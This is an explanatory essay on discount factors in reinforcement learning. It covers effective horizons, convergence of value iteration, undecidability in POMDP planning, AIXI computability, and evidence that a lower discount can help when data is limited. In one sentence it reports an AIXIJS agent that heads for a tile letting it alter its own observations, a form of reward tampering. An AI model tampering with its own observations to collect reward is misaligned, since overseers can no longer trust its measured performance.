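# Discounting the Future for Tractability, and What It Means for Long-Horizon AI Objectives

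## What a discount factor does and why designers add one

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which the designer of a planning or learning system multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Textbooks write it as γ (gamma). If γ is 0.9, a reward of ten points counts as 10 if it arrives immediately, 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. Mathematicians were using the idea by the 1950s, and it is now standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

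Some discounts reflect a real difference in value between earlier and later reward. For example, a firm that can earn interest on its money has good reason to count next year's profit for less than this year's. But many designers add a discount even when later reward matters as much as earlier reward, because it keeps the total reward finite and makes the problem solvable. The system then works towards a goal that differs from its designer's, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

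### Rewards, policies and endless tasks

Reward is a number that the system receives after each action, such as one point whenever a warehouse robot delivers a parcel. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as recharging if the battery is below 20% and otherwise fetching the next parcel. Both are usually modeled with a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a rule giving the reward. These last two rules depend only on the present state and action, much as the legal moves in backgammon depend on the board and the dice, not on earlier moves.

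*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) contains an MDP small enough to work through by hand. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, move and stay. Staying in B always succeeds and earns one point each time, and nothing else gives a reward. From A, moving leads to B with probability 0.8, while staying leads there with probability 0.1. The best policy is to move when in A and stay when in B.

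An episodic task has a last step. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. A continuing task, such as cooling a building year after year, has no last step. If a task is certain to end, the designer can add up the reward. In a continuing task the total can grow without limit, and if it does, it can't be used to compare policies.

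The two-state problem already has this defect. The best policy takes 1.25 steps on average to get from A to B, while a lazy policy that stays in A until it drifts across by chance takes 10. Both then collect a point per step forever, so both totals are infinite and give no reason to prefer the best policy, even though it is ahead by nearly nine points on average.

Discounting repairs this. The designer scores each policy by the expected value of

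r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now. If no single reward exceeds some maximum r_max, the sum cannot exceed r_max/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a system that is already in B scores 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. For the best policy starting from A, call the score V. The present step earns nothing; after it, the system is in B with probability 0.8 and still in A with probability 0.2. So V = 0.99 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × V), which gives V ≈ 98.8. The same calculation for the lazy policy gives 90.8. Two infinite totals have become two finite numbers, in the right order.

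### How quickly the weight falls

Even a discount factor close to 1 can make distant rewards count for almost nothing. With a γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%.

| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.003% | effectively zero |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 37% | 0.004% |
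| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 99% | 90% |

The effective horizon is roughly how far ahead reward still counts, and it is usually given as 1/(1−γ) steps. This is also the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so a discounted system has the same total weight as one that counts 1/(1−γ) steps in full and ignores the rest. But the discounted system still counts rewards beyond the horizon. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and about 37% of the weight lies beyond it. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give a stricter measure, the most that rewards from step τ onwards can add to the score, which is γ^τ × r_max/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, this falls below 1% of the largest possible score after 459 steps.

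The designer chooses what counts as a step, so γ is hard to interpret without knowing how long a step lasts. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is ten seconds for a robot that chooses ten actions a second and 25 years for a retailer that makes one decision a season.

The value of γ can also change which action is best. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) describe a single choice among three one-way paths, each leading to a loop that gives points at every step. The loops give 2, 10 and 11 points a step and take two, five and six steps to reach, respectively. At γ = 0.9, the paths are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5 points, so the five-step path is narrowly the best. At γ = 0.2, the two-step path is best.

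The two-step path is best for γ below about 0.58, the five-step path from there up to 10/11 (about 0.91), and the six-step path above that. Without a discount, the six-step path yields the most reward over any run longer than 16 steps. A designer who wanted the most reward over a long run but chose γ = 0.9 for convenience would therefore get a system that always takes the five-step path instead of the six-step one.

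### Discounts that belong to the problem and discounts that do not

Dewanto and Gallagher classify discounts by where γ comes from. An inherent discount is part of the description of the environment, while an instrumental discount (which they call "artificial") is part of the solution method. The designer adds an instrumental discount to bound the sum of rewards or to help an algorithm, even though γ corresponds to nothing in the environment.

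Interest is the most familiar source of an inherent discount. QuantEcon, a set of teaching materials on computational economics, converts an interest rate r into a discount factor of 1/(1+r), so at 5% a year a payment of 100 due in twelve months is worth about 95.2 now. Pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, would exist even without interest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces its formal treatment to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived a constant discount factor from axioms about preference. The two most important axioms are that people's preferences depend on relative delays, not calendar dates, and that people prefer an earlier reward to an otherwise equal later one. Economists therefore treat the discount factor, γ, as a fact about the person they are modelling, whereas in reinforcement learning,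 according to the survey, it is often a setting that the user tunes.

Dewanto and Gallagher's remaining inherent discount represents a fixed chance at each step that the process stops for reasons outside the system's control, such as someone switching the robot off or an engine failing in bad weather.

Imagining a computer that could solve the undiscounted problem instantly separates the cases fairly well. A bank with that computer would still discount next year's income, but a designer who had added γ only to make the calculation work would remove it.

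Uncertainty about the distant future justifies discounting for risks that the model leaves out, but not for risks already in its transition probabilities. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* gives this uncertainty as the reason for discounting, since outcomes become less certain the longer they are delayed. But the discounted sum is already an expected value. If a reward 100 steps away has only a 10% chance of arriving, the expectation cuts its value to a tenth, and γ then reduces it again, counting the same risk twice.

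Dewanto and Gallagher add that interpretations of an instrumental discount are as artificial as the discount itself. The discount for the robot that acts ten times a second under γ = 0.99 can be read as interest of about 1% every tenth of a second, or as mortality that implies an average life of ten seconds, but neither describes the robot.

### A discount as a chance of stopping

The mortality reading has an exact mathematical basis. Suppose that after each reward the process ends with probability 1−γ and continues with probability γ, independently each time and whatever the system does. The reward at step t arrives only if the process has continued t times, which has probability γᵗ, so it contributes γᵗ × rₜ to the expected total. Adding up these contributions gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the discounted sum.

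So the expected undiscounted reward over a random lifetime equals the discounted reward over an endless one. This holds for every policy, so both ways of scoring rank policies identically. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the average number of rewards collected before the process stops. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) models a decision-maker with this kind of random lifetime and matches a factor of 0.95 to a mean lifetime of 19 periods. The formula 1/(1−γ) gives 20 because it also counts the starting period.

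All of this assumes that the process is equally likely to end whatever the system does. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that γ is the same in every state and for every action, so it may misdescribe a process whose end depends on either. For example, a delivery drone might have two routes. The fast route earns 1 point per flight, with a 1% chance that the drone crashes for good afterwards. The slow route earns 0.9 points, with a 0.1% chance of a crash. Over the drone's lifetime, the fast route yields an average of 1/0.01 = 100 points, and the slow route yields 0.9/0.001 = 900.

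If the designer leaves crashes out of the model and accounts for them only through γ = 0.99, the fast route scores 100 and the other 90, so the drone takes the fast route. Changing γ does not help, because any single value scales both routes alike and the fast route always has the higher reward per flight. Using a fixed γ this way amounts to assuming that the system cannot affect its own survival. The designer has to instead add the crash to the MDP as a state that the drone cannot leave, and make the probability of entering it depend on the route.

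The equivalence also does not hold when the chance of failure changes over time. A machine that wears out becomes more likely to fail at each step, so its probability of lasting t steps is not γᵗ for any constant γ.

### From mail-order catalogues to machine learning

Richard Bellman, who founded dynamic programming, the theory of multi-step decisions, had studied discounted totals by 1957. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, researchers then responded to the difficulty with infinite totals in two ways. Howard (1960), in the book that helped establish MDPs as a subject, used the average reward per step, which stays finite however long the process runs. Two years later, David Blackwell approached the problem through discounting.

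Howard (2002) recalled the practical problem behind his book, a project for the retailer Sears, Roebuck on its policy for mailing catalogues. The model had about 50 states and changed state once a season, and the reward was the marginal profit less the cost of the catalogues. The team used vacuum-tube computers to find the best policy both for discounted present value and for average reward. The predicted profit increase was a few percent, or several million dollars a year. The discount needed no special defence here, since interest rates apply to a company's future profits.

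Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, also began with income, valuing a unit received n days from now at βⁿ, where β is the discount factor. But he also wanted results for β = 1, the case with no discount, which he described as "substantially more difficult". He treated it as the limit of cases with β below 1, an approach he thought simpler than Howard's. This is an early and unusually clear example of the instrumental use of discounting, because Blackwell uses the discount to reach an undiscounted answer and tracks what happens as β approaches 1.

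Reinforcement learning researchers adopted discounting less carefully. By 1993 it was so common that Schwartz (1993) found the reasons for it unclear, and asked in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, "Is it out of desire or necessity?" He argued that it was neither and proposed a learning method without discounting. Soon afterwards, *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Average-Payoff Markovian Decision Processes* noted that researchers had worked almost exclusively on discounted sums.

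Kaelbling and colleagues wrote that γ can be read as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a "mathematical trick" to bound an infinite sum. They named tractability as a dominant reason for the attention that the discounted model had received. Thirty years later, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) call discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*. They come from motion planning, which seldom needs discounting because a plan ends when the robot reaches its goal, so the total cost is finite. They allow that discounting may be fine in settings as unpredictable as financial markets, but they consider it a dangerous departure from the real cost in robotics.

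### When the real goal has no discount

Researchers disagree about planning or training with γ below 1 when the designer's real goal gives equal weight to equal reward at every time. Some accept the discount as a compromise, because without it the computation may fail to converge or may take too much computing power. Others argue that a deliberately short horizon can produce better results even by the long-run standard, since a system with limited data estimates the distant future badly. A third view is that a γ close enough to 1 does no harm, because the policy that is best under it is also best for the undiscounted goal. Schwartz, as well as Georgiev and colleagues, would drop the discount and optimise the real objective directly, whether as average reward per step or as the total cost of reaching a goal.

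## The case that planning needs a discount

Researchers who accept the discount as a compromise argue that planning needs it for practical reasons. Without it, a plan's score may be undefined, the calculations may never converge, or the planning problem may be one that no program can solve.

### Scores that always exist

No discounted score can exceed r_max/(1−γ), so a designer can compare any two policies in any environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, rely on this in environments much more general than an MDP, where the next observation can depend on the entire history. An optimal policy still exists in all of them if rewards are bounded, the system has finitely many actions and observations, and the discount weights have a finite sum.

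Average reward per step is also finite, but using it requires the designer to know more about the environment. Suppose a robot can go through a one-way door into either of two halls, one with plenty of parcels and one with few. Its long-run average depends on which hall it enters, so the best average it can achieve depends on where it starts. The theory of average reward treats such environments separately from those in which every policy ends up circulating through a single set of states. As Dewanto and Gallagher point out, a learning system isn't given the transition probabilities, so its designer has to estimate or assume which kind of environment it is in. Discounted reward avoids this step because its theory is the same for both kinds.

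### Why the calculation settles

Most methods for solving MDPs use a calculation named after Bellman. The planner keeps a table with one number per state, its current estimate of the best discounted score obtainable from that state. To update the entry for a state s, it considers each action in turn. It takes the immediate reward, averages the present estimates for the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and multiplies that average by γ before adding it to the reward. The largest result over all the actions becomes the new entry:

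new v(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ × Σ p(s′|s,a) × v(s′) ]

Value iteration consists of doing this for every state and then repeating the whole round.

In the two-state problem from the previous section, the true values at γ = 0.9 are 10 for B and about 8.78 for A. If the planner starts every entry at zero, the entries change as follows.

| Round | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Largest error |
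|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.71 | 7.29 |

The largest error falls by exactly a tenth each time. In other problems it may fall faster, but never more slowly. The proof compares any two tables of estimates that differ by at most d in any state. For a given action, the averages over next states also differ by at most d, because an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap. Multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γd, and the immediate reward is the same in both calculations. The two tables therefore give each action scores within γd of each other, so their highest scores are also within γd of each other.

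Suppose one of the two tables holds the true values. The update leaves that table unchanged, because the best score from a state already equals the best combination of immediate reward and discounted later score. Each update therefore shrinks the other table's distance from the true values to at most γ times what it was. Because the update shrinks the distance between any two tables in this way, it is called a contraction. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an update leaves exactly one table unchanged, and that repeated updates approach that table from any starting point.

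The proof also tells the designer when to stop. If all rewards lie between 0 and r_max, a table of zeros is wrong by at most r_max/(1−γ), so after k rounds the error is at most γᵏ × r_max/(1−γ). Requiring this to be no more than ε and solving for k gives

k ≥ ln( r_max / (ε(1−γ)) ) / ln(1/γ)

With r_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 917 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, making the error ten times smaller takes only about 229 more rounds. Lengthening the horizon adds far more, because for γ near 1 the number of rounds grows slightly faster than the effective horizon.

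A policy can lose more than the error in the value estimates it is based on. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the planner can misjudge the difference between two actions by up to 2γε. It may do this at every step, for a total discounted loss of at most 2γε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, values accurate to 0.01 could in the worst case produce a policy that loses almost 2 points out of a possible 100. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.01, the planner needs 1,443 rounds instead of 917, which is still modest and can be calculated before starting.

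At γ = 1 the guarantee no longer holds, because an update that multiplies the error by at most 1 may not reduce it. In the two-state problem, the estimate for B goes 1, 2, 3 and keeps growing without limit. The calculation can also fail when the totals stay small. For example, a machine might alternate between two states, gaining a point in one and losing a point in the other. Starting from zeros, the estimates become 1 and −1 after one round, return to 0 and 0 after the second, and repeat this cycle forever. At γ = 0.9, the same updates settle at about 0.53 and −0.53.

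A planner can also calculate a policy's values by solving one linear equation per state, but this has a similar problem. With γ below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. At γ = 1, adding the same amount to every value in a solution gives another solution, so the equations have either infinitely many solutions or none. In matrix terms, Dewanto and Gallagher state that I − γP has an inverse and I − P does not, where P holds the transition probabilities under the policy. Some methods that learn approximate values from experience need that inverse to converge.

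These failures affect endless tasks. If a task is certain to end under every policy, value iteration converges without a discount, because the chance of ending reduces the weight of later rewards as γ would. Average-reward methods for endless tasks need a modified update because the basic one may not converge.

### How far ahead a planner has to look

Value iteration needs an entry for every state, which is impossible for many real problems. A control panel with 30 on/off switches has over a billion states. The alternative is to search forward from the present state and consider only the futures that can follow from it. In an endless task, such a search has to stop somewhere, and a discount lets the designer calculate where it can safely stop.

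The planner can ignore rewards from step τ onwards if the most they can add, γ^τ × r_max/(1−γ), is no more than ε. The smallest τ for which that holds is

τ = ⌈ log_γ( ε(1−γ) / r_max ) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the formula for the number of rounds of value iteration, for a simple reason: after k rounds from a table of zeros, the entries are the best discounted scores obtainable in exactly k steps. With r_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, and a choice between two actions at every step, the search grows as follows.

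| γ | Steps to search | Possible sequences of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.99 | 917 | 10²⁷⁶ |
| 0.999 | 11,508 | 10³⁴⁶⁴ |

Even in a world without chance, a computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 2,300 years for the first row. If each action had two possible outcomes, that row would grow to about 5 × 10³⁹ paths. The discount therefore makes exhaustive search finite, but the search is still infeasible unless the designer accepts a coarse answer. At γ = 0.9, if the designer accepts an error of up to a tenth of the largest possible score, the search needs only 22 steps, or 4.2 million sequences.

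*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) gave the best-known guarantee for searches of this kind. Its planner needs only a simulator. From the present state it tries each of the k actions C times, then does the same from every state it reaches, to a depth of H steps. It then works back towards the present, averaging over the samples and choosing the best action at each point. The running time is on the order of (kC)^H. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so in principle the method works even if there are infinitely many.

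The depth H still grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), and the number of simulator calls grows exponentially with H. Two actions, ten samples of each and a depth of 66 would take about 10⁸⁶ calls, and the guarantee requires far more than ten samples. Kearns and colleagues also proved that any planner relying only on a simulator needs exponentially many calls in the worst case. Advocates of discounting can still point out that H is finite. In an endless task at γ = 1, no finite depth guarantees a good decision, since a reward large enough to change the decision could lie just beyond it.

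Practical planners often impose a much shorter limit of their own. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes a browser demonstration of several theoretical agents that plan by sampling possible futures, with separate settings for the discount function and the planning horizon. In one experiment, an agent with a horizon of six steps looks for a reward dispenser in a maze. When a tile that would let it alter its own observations comes within six steps, it abandons the search and heads for the tile. No discount could have made it respond to the tile earlier. Here the cutoff keeps the calculation manageable, and the discount only affects how the planner weighs outcomes within the horizon.

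A discount can also help when the horizon is finite but very long. Working backwards from the end takes one round per step, so a task of a billion steps takes a billion rounds, even though the number one billion has only 30 binary digits. For discounted problems, Tseng (1990), in *Solving H-horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to log(H)*, found an algorithm whose running time grows with the number of digits, provided γ stays below some fixed value less than 1.

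### Questions that no program can answer

Running time is not a decisive argument for discounting when the planner can always see which state it is in. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* covers three versions of the problem: a finite horizon, an endless horizon with a discount, and an endless horizon with average cost. Computers can solve all three in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The average-cost version has no discount, so planning problems of this kind can be tractable without one.

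The discount matters more when the planner has only partial information, like a robot whose sensors can't tell two corridors apart. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no program can always determine, even with unlimited time and memory, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability.

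Their proof adapts an earlier result about probabilistic finite automata. These are machines that read a string of letters and move at random between a fixed number of states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. No program can always determine whether there is a string that leaves such a machine in an accepting state with more than a given probability. If the letters are actions, a string is a plan for someone who acts without seeing anything, which is an extreme case of partial observation. A general planning program would therefore also solve the automata problem, which is impossible.

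Madani and colleagues showed that it is also undecidable whether any policy scores above a given threshold under discounted reward, undiscounted total reward or average reward, so this proof alone does not favour discounting. Discounting helps when the designer will accept an approximate answer, because the planner can then cut off the future after τ steps. Only finitely many plans of that length exist, so a program can score them all, and the best is within ε of the optimum. The exact question stays undecidable because the best possible score might equal the threshold, and then the planner could never tell from ever-closer estimates whether the optimum exceeds it.

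Without a discount, even the approximate question can be undecidable. The 1999 abstract extends the undecidability results to approximation problems without excluding discounted ones, but the truncation argument shows that discounted problems can be approximated. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), restricts the claim to undiscounted objectives. This is the best evidence that an endless task may need a discount, since a discount can let a computer approximately solve a problem that it otherwise couldn't.

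Finite totals are not enough to make planning decidable. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) considers tasks in which the only reward comes from reaching a goal, after which nothing more happens. The undiscounted total can never exceed the value of the goal, so every plan has a finite score and the designer can compare them. The problem is still undecidable, because nothing limits how long a successful plan might be. A discount gives the planner a date after which it can stop looking.

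Approximate methods also appeared earlier for discounted POMDPs. In *Discretized Approximations for POMDP with Average Cost*, Yu and Bertsekas (2004) proposed a way to compute lower bounds on cost from a finite sample of possible beliefs about the state. Several such schemes already existed for discounted problems, but theirs appeared to be the first for average cost. This gave a practitioner in 2004 a reason to prefer the discount, though it also shows that undiscounted methods can catch up.

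### The ideal agent AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal agent in an unknown world. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, in a broad sense, and gives more weight to those with simpler programs. It takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but Leike and Hutter asked how far from computable it is under different horizons.

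For a model of a perfect agent, the most researchers hope for is limit computability. A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually get as close as anyone likes to the right answer, even if there is no way to tell when they are that close. No ordinary computer can approximate quantities beyond that level in this way. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, argues that any model of a perfect agent should be limit computable, since otherwise practical work has nothing to approximate.

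Leike and Hutter compared agents that discount future rewards and have no end date with agents that count every reward equally up to a fixed lifetime. They found the following for policies within ε of the optimum.

| Agent | Discounted, no end date | Undiscounted, fixed lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment | Computable | Computable |
| AIXI with Hutter's original definition of value | Not always limit computable | Limit computable |
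| AIXI with a revised definition | Limit computable | Limit computable |

The upper left entry uses the truncation argument again. The planner finds the point beyond which less than ε/2 of the remaining discount weight lies, ignores everything after it, and calculates the value of what comes before. Finding the exact optimum is harder, even in a known environment, because two actions may have exactly equal values and no finite calculation can confirm the tie. Exact planning in POMDPs is hard for much the same reason.

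The middle row results from a quirk in the original definition, which counts reward only in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action earns a full point and then the world ends, while another earns a thousandth of a point and the world continues with no further reward. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the thousandth of a point. The revised definition also counts the full point, and this change makes it possible to approximate the discounted agent.

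In every row, the fixed lifetime does at least as well as the discount. Computability here comes from limiting how much of the future can matter, and a designer can do that without giving later rewards less weight. The table doesn't include an agent that counts every reward equally forever, because Leike and Hutter's framework requires the weights to have a finite sum.

### Why not use an end date instead?

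A fixed end date can even take less computation than a discount. To maximize total reward over exactly 1,000 steps, a designer can work backwards from the last step and get an exact answer in 1,000 Bellman updates at γ = 1. A discount factor of 0.999 also has an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, but value iteration starting from zeros needs 4,603 rounds at that γ to guarantee an error below 1% of the largest possible score. The resulting policy is also for discounted reward rather than the 1,000-step total the designer wanted.

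The end date has its own drawbacks. The best action then depends on how much time is left, so the planner may need a separate rule for each of the 1,000 steps, whereas one rule is enough for all of them under a constant γ. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball player, who should shoot from beyond half court only in the final seconds. Many tasks also have no natural end. If the designer of a building's cooling system picked an arbitrary date ten years away, the planner would have no reason to avoid damaging the equipment on the last day.

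Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, introduces discounting because a fixed lifespan prevents him from studying how an agent behaves as time goes on without limit. A moving horizon may not help either. Hutter warns that an agent that always plans up to step k², where k is the present step, can perform very poorly.

But Hutter solves his problem with a nonstandard discount. He wants an agent in an unknown environment to end up doing as well as one that knew the environment from the start. A constant γ rules this out in general, because the effective horizon never grows. At γ = 0.99, the next 100 steps always carry about 63% of the remaining weight, so using them to explore puts as large a share of that weight at risk after a million steps as it did at the beginning. Hutter's alternative gives the reward at step k a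 weight of 1/k². These weights also have a finite sum, but the horizon lengthens with time, and after a million steps the next 100 carry only about 0.01% of the remaining weight. He shows that, with weights like these, agents can learn to do as well as an informed agent in any MDP where some policy keeps returning to every state. However, one fixed rule is generally no longer optimal under such weights.

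### An easier problem with a different answer

These results concern how hard it is to solve the discounted problem, not whether the solution serves the designer's original goal. In the three-path problem from the previous section, value iteration at γ = 0.9 takes at most 89 rounds to bring every estimate within 0.01 of its true value. It then selects the five-step path instead of the six-step path the designer wants, and running more rounds would not change that choice.

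The undecidable cases have the same gap. Suppose a robot can take a long route that always reaches its goal after 2,000 steps, or a shortcut that has a 1% chance of reaching the goal immediately and otherwise leaves the robot stuck. If only reaching the goal matters, the long route is a hundred times better. At γ = 0.99, the long route is worth about two billionths of the goal's value and the shortcut is worth a hundredth, so a discounted planner takes the shortcut. The discount lets the planner stop searching, but only by making the long route count for almost nothing. A faster computer would make the same choice, because the shortcut is the best plan for the discounted goal.

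## The case that a shorter horizon can serve the long run better

In the examples so far, the planner knows exactly where each route leads, so planning with a lower γ can only reduce its long-run reward. Most real planners work from estimates, which usually get worse further into the future. Some researchers therefore argue that an agent with little data or a rough model can earn more undiscounted reward by planning with a lower γ than its designer's goal implies.

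Suppose a warehouse robot can take an east or a west corridor. The east corridor has a parcel in it, worth one point immediately. Each corridor then leads either to a full storeroom, worth ten points on the next step, or to an empty one. The chance of a full storeroom is one half either way, so east is better by a point. But the robot has tried each corridor only twice, and it treats the frequencies it observed as the true chances. There is a 31% chance that west led to full storerooms more often in those trials. If so, a robot that counts later reward in full goes west and loses a point on average. At γ = 0.05, the ten points count for only half a point, so the robot always goes east. It earns more undiscounted reward on average because estimates that are mostly noise can't change its choice.

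The low γ would hurt the robot's results if the corridors really differed. If west led to a full storeroom 90% of the time and east 10%, going west would gain seven points on average, but the robot with γ = 0.05 would never do it. A low γ also helps less when the robot has more data. When the corridors are equally good, an undiscounted robot that has tried each one 100 times chooses wrongly only about 7% of the time.

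### Fewer policies to choose from

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) analyses this trade-off using two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, is part of the goal, while the planner uses the guidance discount factor, γ. The planner estimates the environment from data, treats the estimate as exact and finds the best policy for it under γ. Its planning loss is how far that policy falls short of the best possible one when both are scored in the real environment using γ_eval.

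One explanation for the benefit of a lower discount factor, γ, is that it protects against overfitting, which means fitting the noise in a dataset as well as the pattern. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every data point and still predict new points badly. Statisticians often prevent this by restricting which curves they consider, and a lower γ restricts policies in a similar way.

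To show this, Jiang and colleagues fix the states, actions and rewards, and count the policies that would be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so exactly one policy qualifies unless two actions tie. Raising γ can add policies to the set but never removes any. If the highest available reward differs between states, then for γ close enough to 1 the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

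Any policy that is optimal in some environment at γ = 0.9 is also optimal in some environment at γ = 0.99. The proof uses a slowed-down copy of the first environment, in which the system has a 10/11 chance at each step of staying where it is, whatever action it takes. Every policy scores exactly ten times as much in the copy at γ = 0.99 as in the original at γ = 0.9, so the ranking of policies is the same.

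Jiang and colleagues use this count to limit the planning loss. If the planner knows the rewards and has n samples of what follows each action in each state, then with probability at least 1−δ the loss is no more than

(γ_eval − γ) × r_max / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2 × r_max / (1−γ)²) × √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

where |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the cost of using the wrong horizon, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second is the cost of errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. As n increases, the value of γ that minimizes the sum therefore moves up.

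The bound is too loose to guide the choice of γ in practice. With ten states, two actions, rewards of at most 1, δ = 0.05 and both discount factors at 0.99, the largest possible loss is 100. If all 1,024 policies could be optimal, the bound drops below 100 only after about 270,000 samples of every action in every state. The bound also doesn't cover an undiscounted goal, since its first term becomes infinite at γ_eval = 1.

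The experiments by Jiang and colleagues give better evidence. They generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, in which each action could lead to five of the states. For each environment, they created 1,000 datasets of each size, with 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories per dataset. Each trajectory recorded ten random actions. They then planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99 and scored the policies at γ_eval = 0.99.

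In a typical environment, the loss was highest at the extremes of γ and lowest in between. The best γ rose with the amount of data in almost all the environments, but its average stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 trajectories. These environments suit a short horizon because each action can lead to half the states, so it rarely starts a long sequence whose reward comes only at the end. The tendency of the best γ to rise with more data is therefore more likely to hold in other problems than the specific values of γ are.

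They found a similar pattern with an accurate simulator and limited computing time. They tested UCT, a planner that samples possible futures, on a game in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, and scored it by total reward per episode. An intermediate search depth always did best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples per decision rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. When there were too few samples, searching deeper spread them over too many possible futures.

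### Errors in the value estimates

Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, had already found that a lower γ helped in Tetris, where the errors came from approximation. Tetris has too many board positions to list each one's value in a table, so their program estimated the values from a set of features. The goal has no discount, because every cleared line counts equally whenever it comes. Yet the program cleared just over 20,000 lines a game when it planned with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, compared with about 4,000 at γ = 1.

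When an agent plans with a lower discount factor γ than its goal's, its loss combines a discount error, from the lower γ, and an approximation error, from inaccurate values. Under standard bounds, the approximation error can grow as fast as 1/(1−γ)³, while the discount error changes more slowly. If the goal's discount factor is 0.9 and each update can be wrong by 1% of the largest possible score, the combined bound is lowest at a planning γ of about 0.77.

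But Petrik and Scherrer also show that this argument overstates the benefit. No policy can lose more than the largest possible score, which grows only as 1/(1−γ), so the standard bounds become far too pessimistic near γ = 1. They therefore offer a second explanation for why a lower γ helps, based on how rarely rewards occur in Tetris. The board is ten squares wide and each piece has four squares, so completing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, but approximation errors can enter at every move. Lowering γ can therefore remove more error than reward.

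In the worked example, where a discount factor γ of 0.99 stands in for the undiscounted goal, this second argument predicts a gain from lowering γ by at least 0.1 only if approximation can lower the score by at least 40% of the largest possible score. The Tetris result is strong evidence that a lower γ can help an undiscounted goal, but the theory explains that result only if the program's value estimates were poor.

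Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, identify what a lower γ does inside a common learning method. A regularizer is a term that discourages a learner from fitting noise, often by penalizing large numbers. In temporal-difference learning, the program moves its estimate V(s) for the present state towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The size of each correction depends on r + γV(s′) − V(s), which can also be written as

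(γ/γ_eval) × [ (γ_eval/γ) × r + γ_eval × V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ) × V(s) ]

The bracket contains an update that uses the goal's own discount factor, with slightly larger rewards and an extra term that pulls V(s) towards zero. A penalty of c × V(s)², with c = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ), would produce that extra term. Learning at γ = 0.9 when the goal's discount factor is 0.99 therefore gives the same estimates at every step as learning at 0.99 with rewards 10% larger, a learning rate 9% smaller and a penalty of 0.05 × V(s)².

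The learner applies this penalty only when it visits a state, so rarely visited states get little of it and unvisited states get none. In small random grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ improved value estimates most when data was scarce but spread evenly over the states. They also trained simulated robots and scored them without a discount. With 200,000 steps of experience, a γ of around 0.99 did best, and with less experience, lower values generally did better.

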